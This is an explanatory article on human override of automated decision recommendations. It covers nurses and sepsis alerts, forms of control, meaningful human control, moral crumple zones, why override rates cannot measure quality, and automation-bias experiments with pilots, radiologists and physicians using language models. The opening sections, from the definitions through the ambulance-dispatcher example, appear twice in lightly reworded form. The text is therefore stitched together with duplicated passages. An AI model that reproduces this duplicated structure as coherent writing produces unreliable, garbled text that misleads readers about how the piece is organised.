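# Human override of automated recommendations, and keeping overrides from being used against the people who make them

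## What an override is and when it amounts to control

Many organisations use software that recommends a decision, which a person then accepts or rejects. Hospitals use it to flag patients who may have a dangerous infection, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and employers to pick out workers for dismissal. The software is the recommender, the person who receives its output and makes or confirms the decision is the operator, and the person the decision concerns is the decision subject. An override is a decision by the operator that goes against the recommendation. Laws and ethical guidelines often treat the power to override as the safeguard that keeps a human in control, but operators can formally have this power and still have good reason never to use it.

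Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that a patient had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm did not account for the patient's leukaemia. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises her June 2023 interview with the Wall Street Journal, reports her saying that nurses had to follow the protocol once the software flagged a patient, needed a physician's approval to override it, and could face discipline if they turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, and the test came back negative. The hospital said that the protocol was recommended, not required, and that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care." Both accounts allow overrides, but they differ on who can decide to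 make one and when a nurse can be disciplined for it.

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, refused to give an elderly woman intravenous fluids that the charge nurse had ordered because of a sepsis alert. He had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant that her kidneys might not clear the fluid and it could end up in her lungs. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that a physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. In IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the physician's alternative was a slow infusion of fluids. In both versions, a superior told Hart to follow the protocol and a physician had to step in.

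It is hard to say how often nurses are in either position. National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Of those nurses, according to Becker's Hospital Review, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because they come from about 250 people answering a union with a stake in the matter.

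### The forms of human control

People use "override" loosely for several different powers. What separates them most is what happens when the operator does nothing.

| Form | What the operator does | What happens if the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Confirms or refuses each proposal | The proposal waits |
| Veto within a time limit | Cancels a proposal before a countdown ends | The proposal takes effect |
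| Editing the output | Changes part of a text, score or plan before it goes out | The output goes out unchanged, or waits for release |
| Ignoring advice | Decides as if the advice were not there | The advice changes nothing |
| Stopping the system | Switches it off or takes manual control | The system keeps running |
| Review after the fact | Reverses or corrects a decision already in force | The decision stands |

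If an operator is distracted, a decision that needs approval is delayed, but one on a countdown takes effect unless someone intervenes. Stopping the system is broader than an override in the strict sense because it ends every recommendation, including the good ones.

Another common classification sorts the arrangements by how closely a person is involved in individual cases. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and intervenes in exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews performance in aggregate. These labels are useful for describing a person's role, but they don't specify what the person can do in that role.

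An override also corrects only one case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone halts or changes a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, developers watch results over many cases and retrain or redesign the software. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report is doing real-time oversight. If she also tells the developers that the software keeps making the same mistake, they can use her corrections for systemic oversight. An organisation therefore has a good reason to keep records of overrides, which is partly why the use of those records in discipline is a difficult problem.

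### Five conditions for real control

Whether any of these powers amounts to control depends on whether the person holding it can oversee the system effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and the available actions), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An employer cannot give people good intentions, but it can influence whether they keep them. In a workplace, these requirements translate into roughly five conditions: authority, time, information independent of the recommender, competence, and no penalty for using the power.

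In a hypothetical case, an ambulance dispatcher's software proposes sending crew A to a cardiac arrest because its map puts that crew four minutes away. The dispatcher has just heard on the radio that an accident has closed the bridge on crew A's route, so she rejects the proposal and sends crew B. The following variations remove one condition at a time.

- **Authority.** A rejection needs a supervisor's approval, and the supervisor is on another call. Crew A leaves.
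- **Time.** The software dispatches crew A after three seconds, and she needs ten to think about the bridge.
- **Independent information.** She has no radio. Her screen shows only the software's own estimate of the arrival time, which is the very number she would need to doubt.
- **Competence.** She hears about the bridge but is new to the city and does not know that crew A has to cross it.
- **No penalty.** Her monthly review counts rejections, and she already has more than her colleagues. She sends crew A and hopes the bridge has reopened.

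The reject button works in all five versions.

Sterz and colleagues call the worst case a "pseudo-option", where a person only seems able to influence the system, for example because the stop button is broken or the workplace disregards the person's input by default. They distinguish this from a real option that is merely unattractive. On that reading, the dispatcher who fears her review still has causal power, but the penalty makes her less willing to use it. The distinction affects the remedy, because a better button would fix a pseudo-option but would not help her.

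## What an override is and when it amounts to control

Many organisations use software that proposes a decision and leave a person to accept or reject it. Hospitals use it to flag patients who may have a dangerous infection, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and employers to pick out workers for discipline. The software is the recommender, the person who receives its output and makes or confirms the decision is the operator, and the person whom the decision concerns is the decision subject. An override is a decision by the operator that goes against the recommendation. Laws and ethical guidelines often treat the power to override as the safeguard that keeps a human in control, but operators can formally have this power and still have good reason never to use it.

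Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, once received an alert that a patient had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm didn't account for the patient's leukaemia. According to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, Beebe said that nurses had to follow the protocol once the software flagged a patient, that an override needed a physician's approval, and that a nurse who turned out to be wrong could face discipline. She drew the blood, and the test came back negative. The hospital said that the protocol was recommended rather than required, and that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care." Both accounts allow overrides, but they differ on who could make one and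 what that person risked.

Adam Hart, an emergency department nurse in Henderson, Nevada, refused when the charge nurse told him to give an elderly woman intravenous fluids after a sepsis alert. He had seen a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant that her kidneys might not clear the fluid and it could end up in her lungs. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that a physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. In IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the physician's alternative was a slow infusion of fluids. In both versions, a superior told Hart to follow the protocol and a physician had to step in.

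It is hard to say how often nurses are in either position. National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 17% of those nurses said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. These last percentages are a rough guide at best, because they come from about 250 people surveyed by a union with a stake in the matter.

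### The forms of human control

People use "override" for several different powers. The most useful way to tell them apart is by what happens when the operator does nothing.

| Form | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Confirms or refuses each proposal | The proposal waits |
| Veto within a time limit | Cancels a proposal before a countdown ends | The proposal takes effect |
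| Editing the output | Changes part of a text, score or plan before it goes out | The output goes out unchanged, or waits for release |
| Ignoring advice | Decides as if the advice were not there | The advice changes nothing |
| Stopping the system | Switches it off or takes manual control | The system keeps running |
| Review after the fact | Reverses or corrects a decision already in force | The decision stands |

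A distracted operator delays a decision if the system waits for approval, but lets it through if the system acts unless stopped before a countdown ends. Stopping the system altogether is broader than an override in the strict sense because it ends every recommendation, including the good ones.

Another common classification is based on how closely a person is involved in individual decisions. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and intervenes in exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The labels are useful for describing a person's position in the process, but they don't specify what the person is able to do in that position.

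An override also corrects only one case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term real-time oversight for halting or changing a single output before it does harm. It distinguishes this from systemic oversight, in which developers watch results over many cases and retrain or redesign the software, and from compliance oversight, in which someone enforces legal and contractual duties. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report is doing real-time oversight. If she also tells the developers that the software keeps making the same mistake, they can use her corrections for systemic oversight. An organisation therefore has a good reason to record overrides, and it cannot protect operators simply by keeping no records.

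### Five conditions for real control

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and the available actions), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An employer cannot give someone good intentions, but it can provide or withhold the conditions that help sustain them. In a workplace, these requirements translate into roughly five conditions: authority, time, information independent of the recommender, competence, and no penalty for using the authority.

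In an invented example, an ambulance dispatcher's software proposes sending crew A to a cardiac arrest because its map puts crew A four minutes away. The dispatcher has just heard on the radio that an accident has closed the bridge on crew A's route, so she rejects the proposal and sends crew B. We can now remove one condition at a time.

- She lacks authority. A rejection needs a supervisor's approval, the supervisor is on another call, and crew A leaves.
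- She lacks time. The software dispatches crew A after three seconds, and she needs ten to think about the bridge.
- She lacks independent information. There is no radio, and her screen shows only the software's own estimate of the arrival time, which is the very number she would need to doubt.
- She lacks competence. She hears about the bridge but is new to the city and does not know that crew A has to cross it.
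- She faces a penalty. Her monthly review counts rejections, and she already has more than her colleagues. She sends crew A and hopes that the bridge has reopened.

The reject button works in all five versions.

Independent information is probably the easiest of these conditions to overlook, because an operator with a screen full of data can seem to have it already. Hart could contradict the alert because he had seen the catheter. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Even an operator with that evidence may weigh it badly after seeing the recommendation. Sterz and colleagues describe how a risk score anchors a judge, who then notices the facts that fit the score. They also list automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid against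 other available evidence, among the obstacles to oversight. One remedy is to have operators form their own view before they see the output. Forcing people to think first seems to reduce anchoring, though it also makes them like the system less.

The penalty condition is harder to classify. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for cases where a person only seems able to influence the system, as with a broken stop button or a workplace that disregards the person's input by default. They distinguish this from a real option that is merely unattractive. On that reading, the dispatcher who fears her review still has causal power, but the penalty makes her less willing to use it. A better button, which could fix a pseudo-option, would not help her.

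Even a small penalty can discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues suggest that operators who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they doubt they can explain themselves well. This is a hypothesis, not an experimental result, and the same paper gives the counterargument that people who expect to justify their conduct may pay closer attention. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, which can have the same effect without any disciplinary rule. Employers ought to punish some overrides, however, such as those of a racist overseeing a university admissions system who rejects every output that ranks people of colour highly. "No penalty" therefore has to mean no penalty for a good-faith override, including a mistaken one, and someone has to decide which overrides were in good faith.

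### Meaningful human control

The idea that a person can be present without being in control has a longer history in the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many states came to agree that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but not on what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a definition. It starts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this theory to processes that run through machines and other people as well as through one brain, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

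Tracking requires the whole decision-making system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The test is whether the system's behaviour would have changed to match if the morally relevant facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with an image classifier that separates wolves from huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but it was tracking the wrong property. It detected snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

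The same question applies to the sepsis protocol. Kidney failure is a strong reason against a large dose of fluid, so a hospital that tracked the reasons for treatment would treat a dialysis patient differently. Hart's hospital did so that day because one nurse looked, refused an order and argued loudly enough for a physician to overhear. On a quieter shift, the same alert might have led to the wrong treatment, and applying the tracking condition means considering such nearby possibilities.

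Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold that same person to account for its effects. In the weapons example, if the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the machine, nobody meets both requirements. This leaves what the literature calls a responsibility gap. The same gap can arise in a hospital if the vendor's engineers know where a model is weak but expect clinicians to catch the errors, while the clinicians answer for the patient but cannot find out why an alert fired.

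Tracing can also place responsibility on someone other than the person who acted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a philosophers' example in which a captain tells a man named Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will die. On the reading they cite, responsibility goes back to the captain, who set up the choice. An employer who disciplines operators for overrides also sets up a choice, though with far lower stakes. An operator who follows a recommendation to avoid discipline has still made a decision, but some of the responsibility belongs to the employer.

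On this account, control does not require an override. The reasons that a system tracks may be those of designers or legislators, and a commander who understands a weapon and deploys it only where it behaves as intended may keep control without approving each shot. Control also does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander can knowingly use a weapon for an unlawful attack while fully controlling it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them, so a hospital can use the conditions to look for gaps in its control over alerts, but not to certify that its control is sufficient.

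### The moral crumple zone

Operators who have little control over an automated system are often still blamed when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs responsibility for the failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases centers on an override. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Emergency pumps started automatically. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut the pumps off, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. They had the authority to override the pumps but lacked the information to do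 it well. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission partly agreed. It found systemic problems but still wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Plant managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

Blame can also fall on someone who failed to override. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the press quickly focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down. The local police chief said his preliminary view was that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, a federal report found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software was controlling the car.

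Elish does not claim that every failure ends this way. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while its display showed that no dose had been delivered. The manufacturer took the blame. Inquiries had gone on for months before the accidents were publicized, and the technicians could detect the fault only through their patients' complaints of pain. The contrast suggests that operators are most exposed to blame when they could, at least formally, have acted differently. A right to override gives them that formal ability, so operators who have the right without the conditions to use it may be worse off than if they had no right at all.

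Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and the headlines about them, so it can't show how common the pattern is. She is also writing about public blame, not legal liability. *Don't blame me* (2026) adds an experiment on how people in this position feel. Participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. If the result holds in real workplaces, a merely formal role weakens operators' own sense of responsibility while outsiders still hold them fully responsible.

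### Two links with personnel decisions

Most operators are much more likely to face the problem in a performance review than in news coverage of a disaster. In those reviews, overrides and personnel decisions are connected in two ways.

An override record is any stored data showing that the operator followed or departed from a recommendation, including timestamps and typed reasons. An employer might use it to take adverse action against the operator, which means dismissal, discipline, a bad review, lost pay or anything else that leaves the operator worse off. Beebe feared this. Her patient, the decision subject, also loses if that fear stops her from overriding a bad recommendation.

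The recommender may instead propose the adverse action itself. For example, software selects a warehouse worker for dismissal, and a manager reviews the proposal and may reject it. Here the manager is the operator and the worker is the decision subject. The worker needs a reviewer who looks at evidence other than the score and has the standing to disagree with it.

*Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) describes California bills that address both situations. SB 1011 would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model, and an earlier version would also have banned performance metrics that may pressure workers to accept the model's recommendations. SB 947 would require a human reviewer to gather independent evidence before relying on an algorithmic recommendation about a worker. Both situations can also arise in one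 workplace. If the dispatcher's rejections feed into a score, and the score generates a proposed warning, her manager has to decide whether to override the warning, and someone may be counting the manager's rejections too.

### Why an override rate cannot measure quality

Employers who want a number usually have one to hand: the override rate, or the share of all recommendations that operators override. The trouble with it shows up in simple arithmetic. Suppose that a decision has two possible answers, so that overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right one. Let *e* be the recommender's error rate. Let the catch rate *c* be the share of its errors that operators override, and the false override rate *f* the share of its correct outputs that they override. Two kinds of error remain at the end, those the operators missed and those they introduced:

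final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f* = *e* − *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

If a recommender errs in a fraction *e* of cases, and operators override a fraction *c* of its wrong recommendations and a fraction *f* of its correct ones, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. When the recommender errs in 10% of cases, very different groups of operators can produce the same override rate.

| Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | Final error rate |
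|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5% | 18.5% |

Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong. The operators in the top row correct 95 of them and spoil no good ones. Those in the middle row correct 50 and spoil 45, a net reduction of five errors. Those in the bottom row correct 5 and spoil 90, so the decision subjects would have done better with the software alone. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell these groups apart. The final error rate is *e* + *r* − 2*ec*, where *e* is the recommender's error rate, *r* is the override rate and *c* is the catch rate. With *e* at 10% and *r* at 9.5%, the final error rate can range from 0.5% to 19.5%, depending on *c*. An override rate of zero is an exception, because the final error rate then equals the recommender's own.

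Overrides reduce errors only when *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, which means that override precision, the share of overrides that corrected an error, must exceed one half. This is harder to achieve with a better recommender. If the operators in the middle row had a recommender that errs in only 2% of cases, and their catch rate and false override rate stayed the same, the final error rate would be 5.9%, almost three times the recommender's own. However, the formula treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a case of sepsis does much more harm than an unnecessary blood test, operators with a precision below one half may still reduce harm overall.

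Researchers measure the two rates separately when they can check the right answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) computes how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice, counting only cases in which their initial decision differed from the AI's. Workplaces rarely have the right answer so readily available. To estimate a catch rate, someone has to check a sample of the recommendations that operators accepted, because the missed errors are among them. Rejected recommendations are difficult to check for a different reason, which is that no one sees what would have happened if they had been followed. Beebe complied, and a laboratory result showed that the alert had been wrong. Hart's patient never received the large dose of fluid, so his belief that it would have harmed her rests on clinical judgment, and no later entry in her chart could confirm it.

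## Experiments on following a wrong recommendation

To learn how often its staff catch wrong recommendations, a workplace has to search past cases for errors that nobody noticed. This is easier in experiments, because researchers plant the errors themselves. They give people a recommender that is deliberately wrong in some cases, make better evidence available, and count how often people follow the recommender anyway. Psychologists began doing this with flight simulators in the 1990s, and medical researchers have since done it with mammograms and language models.

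### Flight simulators

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing the same simulated flying task with and without an automated aid. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half had the aid, which announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

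The experiment measured omission errors (missing a problem because the aid did not flag it) and commission errors (acting on a wrong recommendation). Each student went through 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported that students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them. The students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, gives the average scores.

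| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. The article's abstract says that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events the aid missed. The students with the aid scored almost exactly the 88 they would have scored by obeying it every time. They made up for between five and six of its twelve failures but got about five of its correct prompts wrong, so their monitoring improved on the aid by less than one event in 100.

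These participants were students earning course credit, but professional pilots have also acted on false alerts. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew alerting system gave a false message of an engine fire. Before the flights, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to the message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

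### Being answerable for accuracy

The same three researchers then tested whether people make fewer of these errors when they have to answer for their work. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), they made some participants accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability reduced automation bias.

Related studies had mixed results. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found that people who felt accountable were less prone to the bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, imposed accountability on professional pilots, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots may already feel answerable for a flight, in which case the experimenter's instruction added little. Another possibility is that conscientious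 people tend both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, but the feeling doesn't cause them to check.

Even with that null result, these studies count against any proposal to shield operators from all scrutiny. If nobody ever examines an operator's decisions, the operator loses one of the few incentives to check that have worked in a laboratory. But the accountability that reduced errors was for getting the answer right, whereas an employer who counts overrides holds people accountable for agreeing with the software. That gives them a reason not to look at the gauge at all. None of these experiments, whose participants were students with no job at stake, tested that kind of accountability.

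A fair reviewer would ask whether the dispatcher who rejected crew A was right to choose crew B, given what she had heard about the bridge. The reviewer would also judge a sample of the proposals she accepted in the same way. Otherwise she has to justify her decisions only when she disagrees with the software, and accepting its proposals becomes the safe choice for her even when they are wrong.

### Mammograms

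Unlike the flight students, radiologists have the evidence directly in front of them and read it for a living. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

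| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

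The gap between the two columns is larger than the harm done by bad suggestions, because it also includes the help radiologists got from good ones. Measuring the harm alone would require comparing these results with the same radiologists reading unaided. The error rate was also artificial. A product that got 30% of its categories wrong would probably not stay in use for long. These figures are therefore better evidence of how radiologists respond to a wrong suggestion than of how often wrong suggestions would harm patients.

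### Physicians and language models

Language models generate fluent arguments for their answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that this makes people more likely to defer, but that the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for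 three of the six cases. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from, giving credit for the possible diagnoses considered, the evidence cited for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed set also lowered the share of cases in which the physician's leading diagnosis was correct, from 90.5% to 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

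These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation lowers performance on the case it concerns. Three of the six cases in the flawed set had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points each. Participants also didn't have to read the advice, and only about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

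However, the trial had no group working without AI, so part of the 14 points may be help that the second group missed, and it is hard to say how large that part is. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 American physicians to use conventional resources with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Unlike the American physicians, the Pakistani physicians had been trained to use the tool, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes recent work suggesting that the benefits may be larger after such training. The American result would otherwise suggest that good advice helps little and that most of the 14 points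 is harm.

A study that also tested people without advice gives clearer evidence that bad advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

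### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

In all of these experiments, the person could find the right answer by looking harder. In hiring and lending, a recommendation can predict performance fairly well and still be objectionable because it discriminates. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents such discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

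The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models' inputs included gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out.

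The 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to choose alone, 474 to choose with a fair model's grades and 477 with a generic model's grades. Their earnings depended on how one of their chosen applicants had actually performed. The researchers told the generic-model group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

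Professionals who chose alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair model, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. The generic model strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, and professionals who saw its grades discriminated against women and Italians. Oversight therefore did not remove the discrimination, and the generic model reversed the gender bias even though everyone using it had read the warning and could ignore its grades.

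Yet these professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, even when a model graded that applicant two steps above the other. The Joint Research Centre said in EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) that overseers largely ignored the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm that performs better than one's own judgment. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by following either model throughout.

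These findings are compatible because a recommendation can have a weak influence on each decision and still shift the overall result when hundreds of people make thousands of decisions. The professionals overrode the fair model partly in favour of the kinds of applicant they already preferred, and followed the generic model more readily when its recommendations matched their own preferences. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

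Oversight may still have helped in this experiment. The professionals followed the generic model's grades so loosely that their choices probably discriminated less than the model alone would have, but no group of applicants was judged only by the model, so this was not tested directly. The professionals' pay also depended entirely on the applicant's performance, so rejecting a profitable but discriminatory grade meant giving up money. That incentive may be realistic, since the 13 professionals interviewed afterwards put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override. Telling people that they may override a discriminatory recommendation is unlikely to help much if their pay and their employer's goals both favour accepting it.

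### Why people follow wrong advice

The researchers behind these experiments propose several explanations, and their designs can separate only some of them.

Reduced vigilance is the best-supported explanation. Skitka and colleagues gave both groups of students the same unannounced events, so general carelessness cannot explain why only the students with the aid missed so many. Having the aid made them monitor less. The aid does not seem to have freed their attention for anything else, because the students who had it were no better at the joystick task and rated the experiment just as difficult.

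Commission errors are harder to explain, because a student who obeys a wrong instruction presses the same button whether they never looked at the gauge or looked and trusted the aid more. The 2000 accountability study attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors to a combination of failing to consider the other information and believing that the aid had superior judgment.

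That belief need not come from overrating the aid. Students in the 1999 experiment thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). But they answered these questions after the session, and those who had relied on the aid most may have described it that way because of how they had used it. The accountability study is better evidence on this point because it changed people's responsibility and then observed their errors.

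Anchoring, the effect that a risk score can have on a judge, is a separate possibility because it can distort people's judgment even when they look at all the evidence. It is plausible for the radiologists because they had the whole image in front of them. But they may also have looked less carefully once they had a category to confirm. To tell the two apart, at least some radiologists would have to record a judgment before seeing the suggestion.

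The mammography study could not test whether a good record creates misplaced trust, because every radiologist saw 10 correct suggestions at the start and none saw early mistakes for comparison. Busy people may also check less, but Skitka and colleagues gave all their students the same tasks and Qazi and colleagues gave all their physicians the same 75 minutes, so neither study tested the effect of workload. The difficulty of checking probably matters as well. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer when an output is harder to verify independently, so a gauge in plain view would be an unusually favourable case for catching errors.

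### Remedies

Skitka tested several inexpensive remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. Some worked alone and some in pairs, with one student acting as co-pilot. Some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. The students also had one of three kinds of training, in which they learned that they could check the aid's instructions, that they must check them, or that people tend to over-rely on such aids. The third kind also covered omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

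Only the explanation of the errors reduced how often students followed wrong instructions. Students who received it still followed an average of 2.6 of the six instructions that their own gauges contradicted (more than 40%), compared with 3.8 for those told that they could check and 3.3 for those told that they must. The explanation did not reduce omission errors. Neither the co-pilot nor the word "Verify" had any effect on either kind of error, which is a problem for employers who hope to meet a duty of oversight with an on-screen reminder or a second signature.

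The Pakistani physicians had much more training than that, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. So 20 hours of instruction, including practice in critical evaluation, is not enough to make people safe from a wrong recommendation. Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the result cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

Explanations are a popular remedy because they may expose the bad reasoning behind a bad recommendation, but they can also make the recommendation more persuasive. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed a case, tried again after seeing a model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the second attempt was often no better than the first, and sometimes worse. Revealing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The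 odds ratio for a failure to improve was about 46 before the physicians saw the reasoning and about 54 afterwards, but the confidence intervals run from about 6 or 7 into the thousands, so the study shows the direction of the effect but very little about its size. It also counts physicians who sensibly ignored a bad answer together with those it misled, since neither group improved. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, drawing on other work, similarly concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations.

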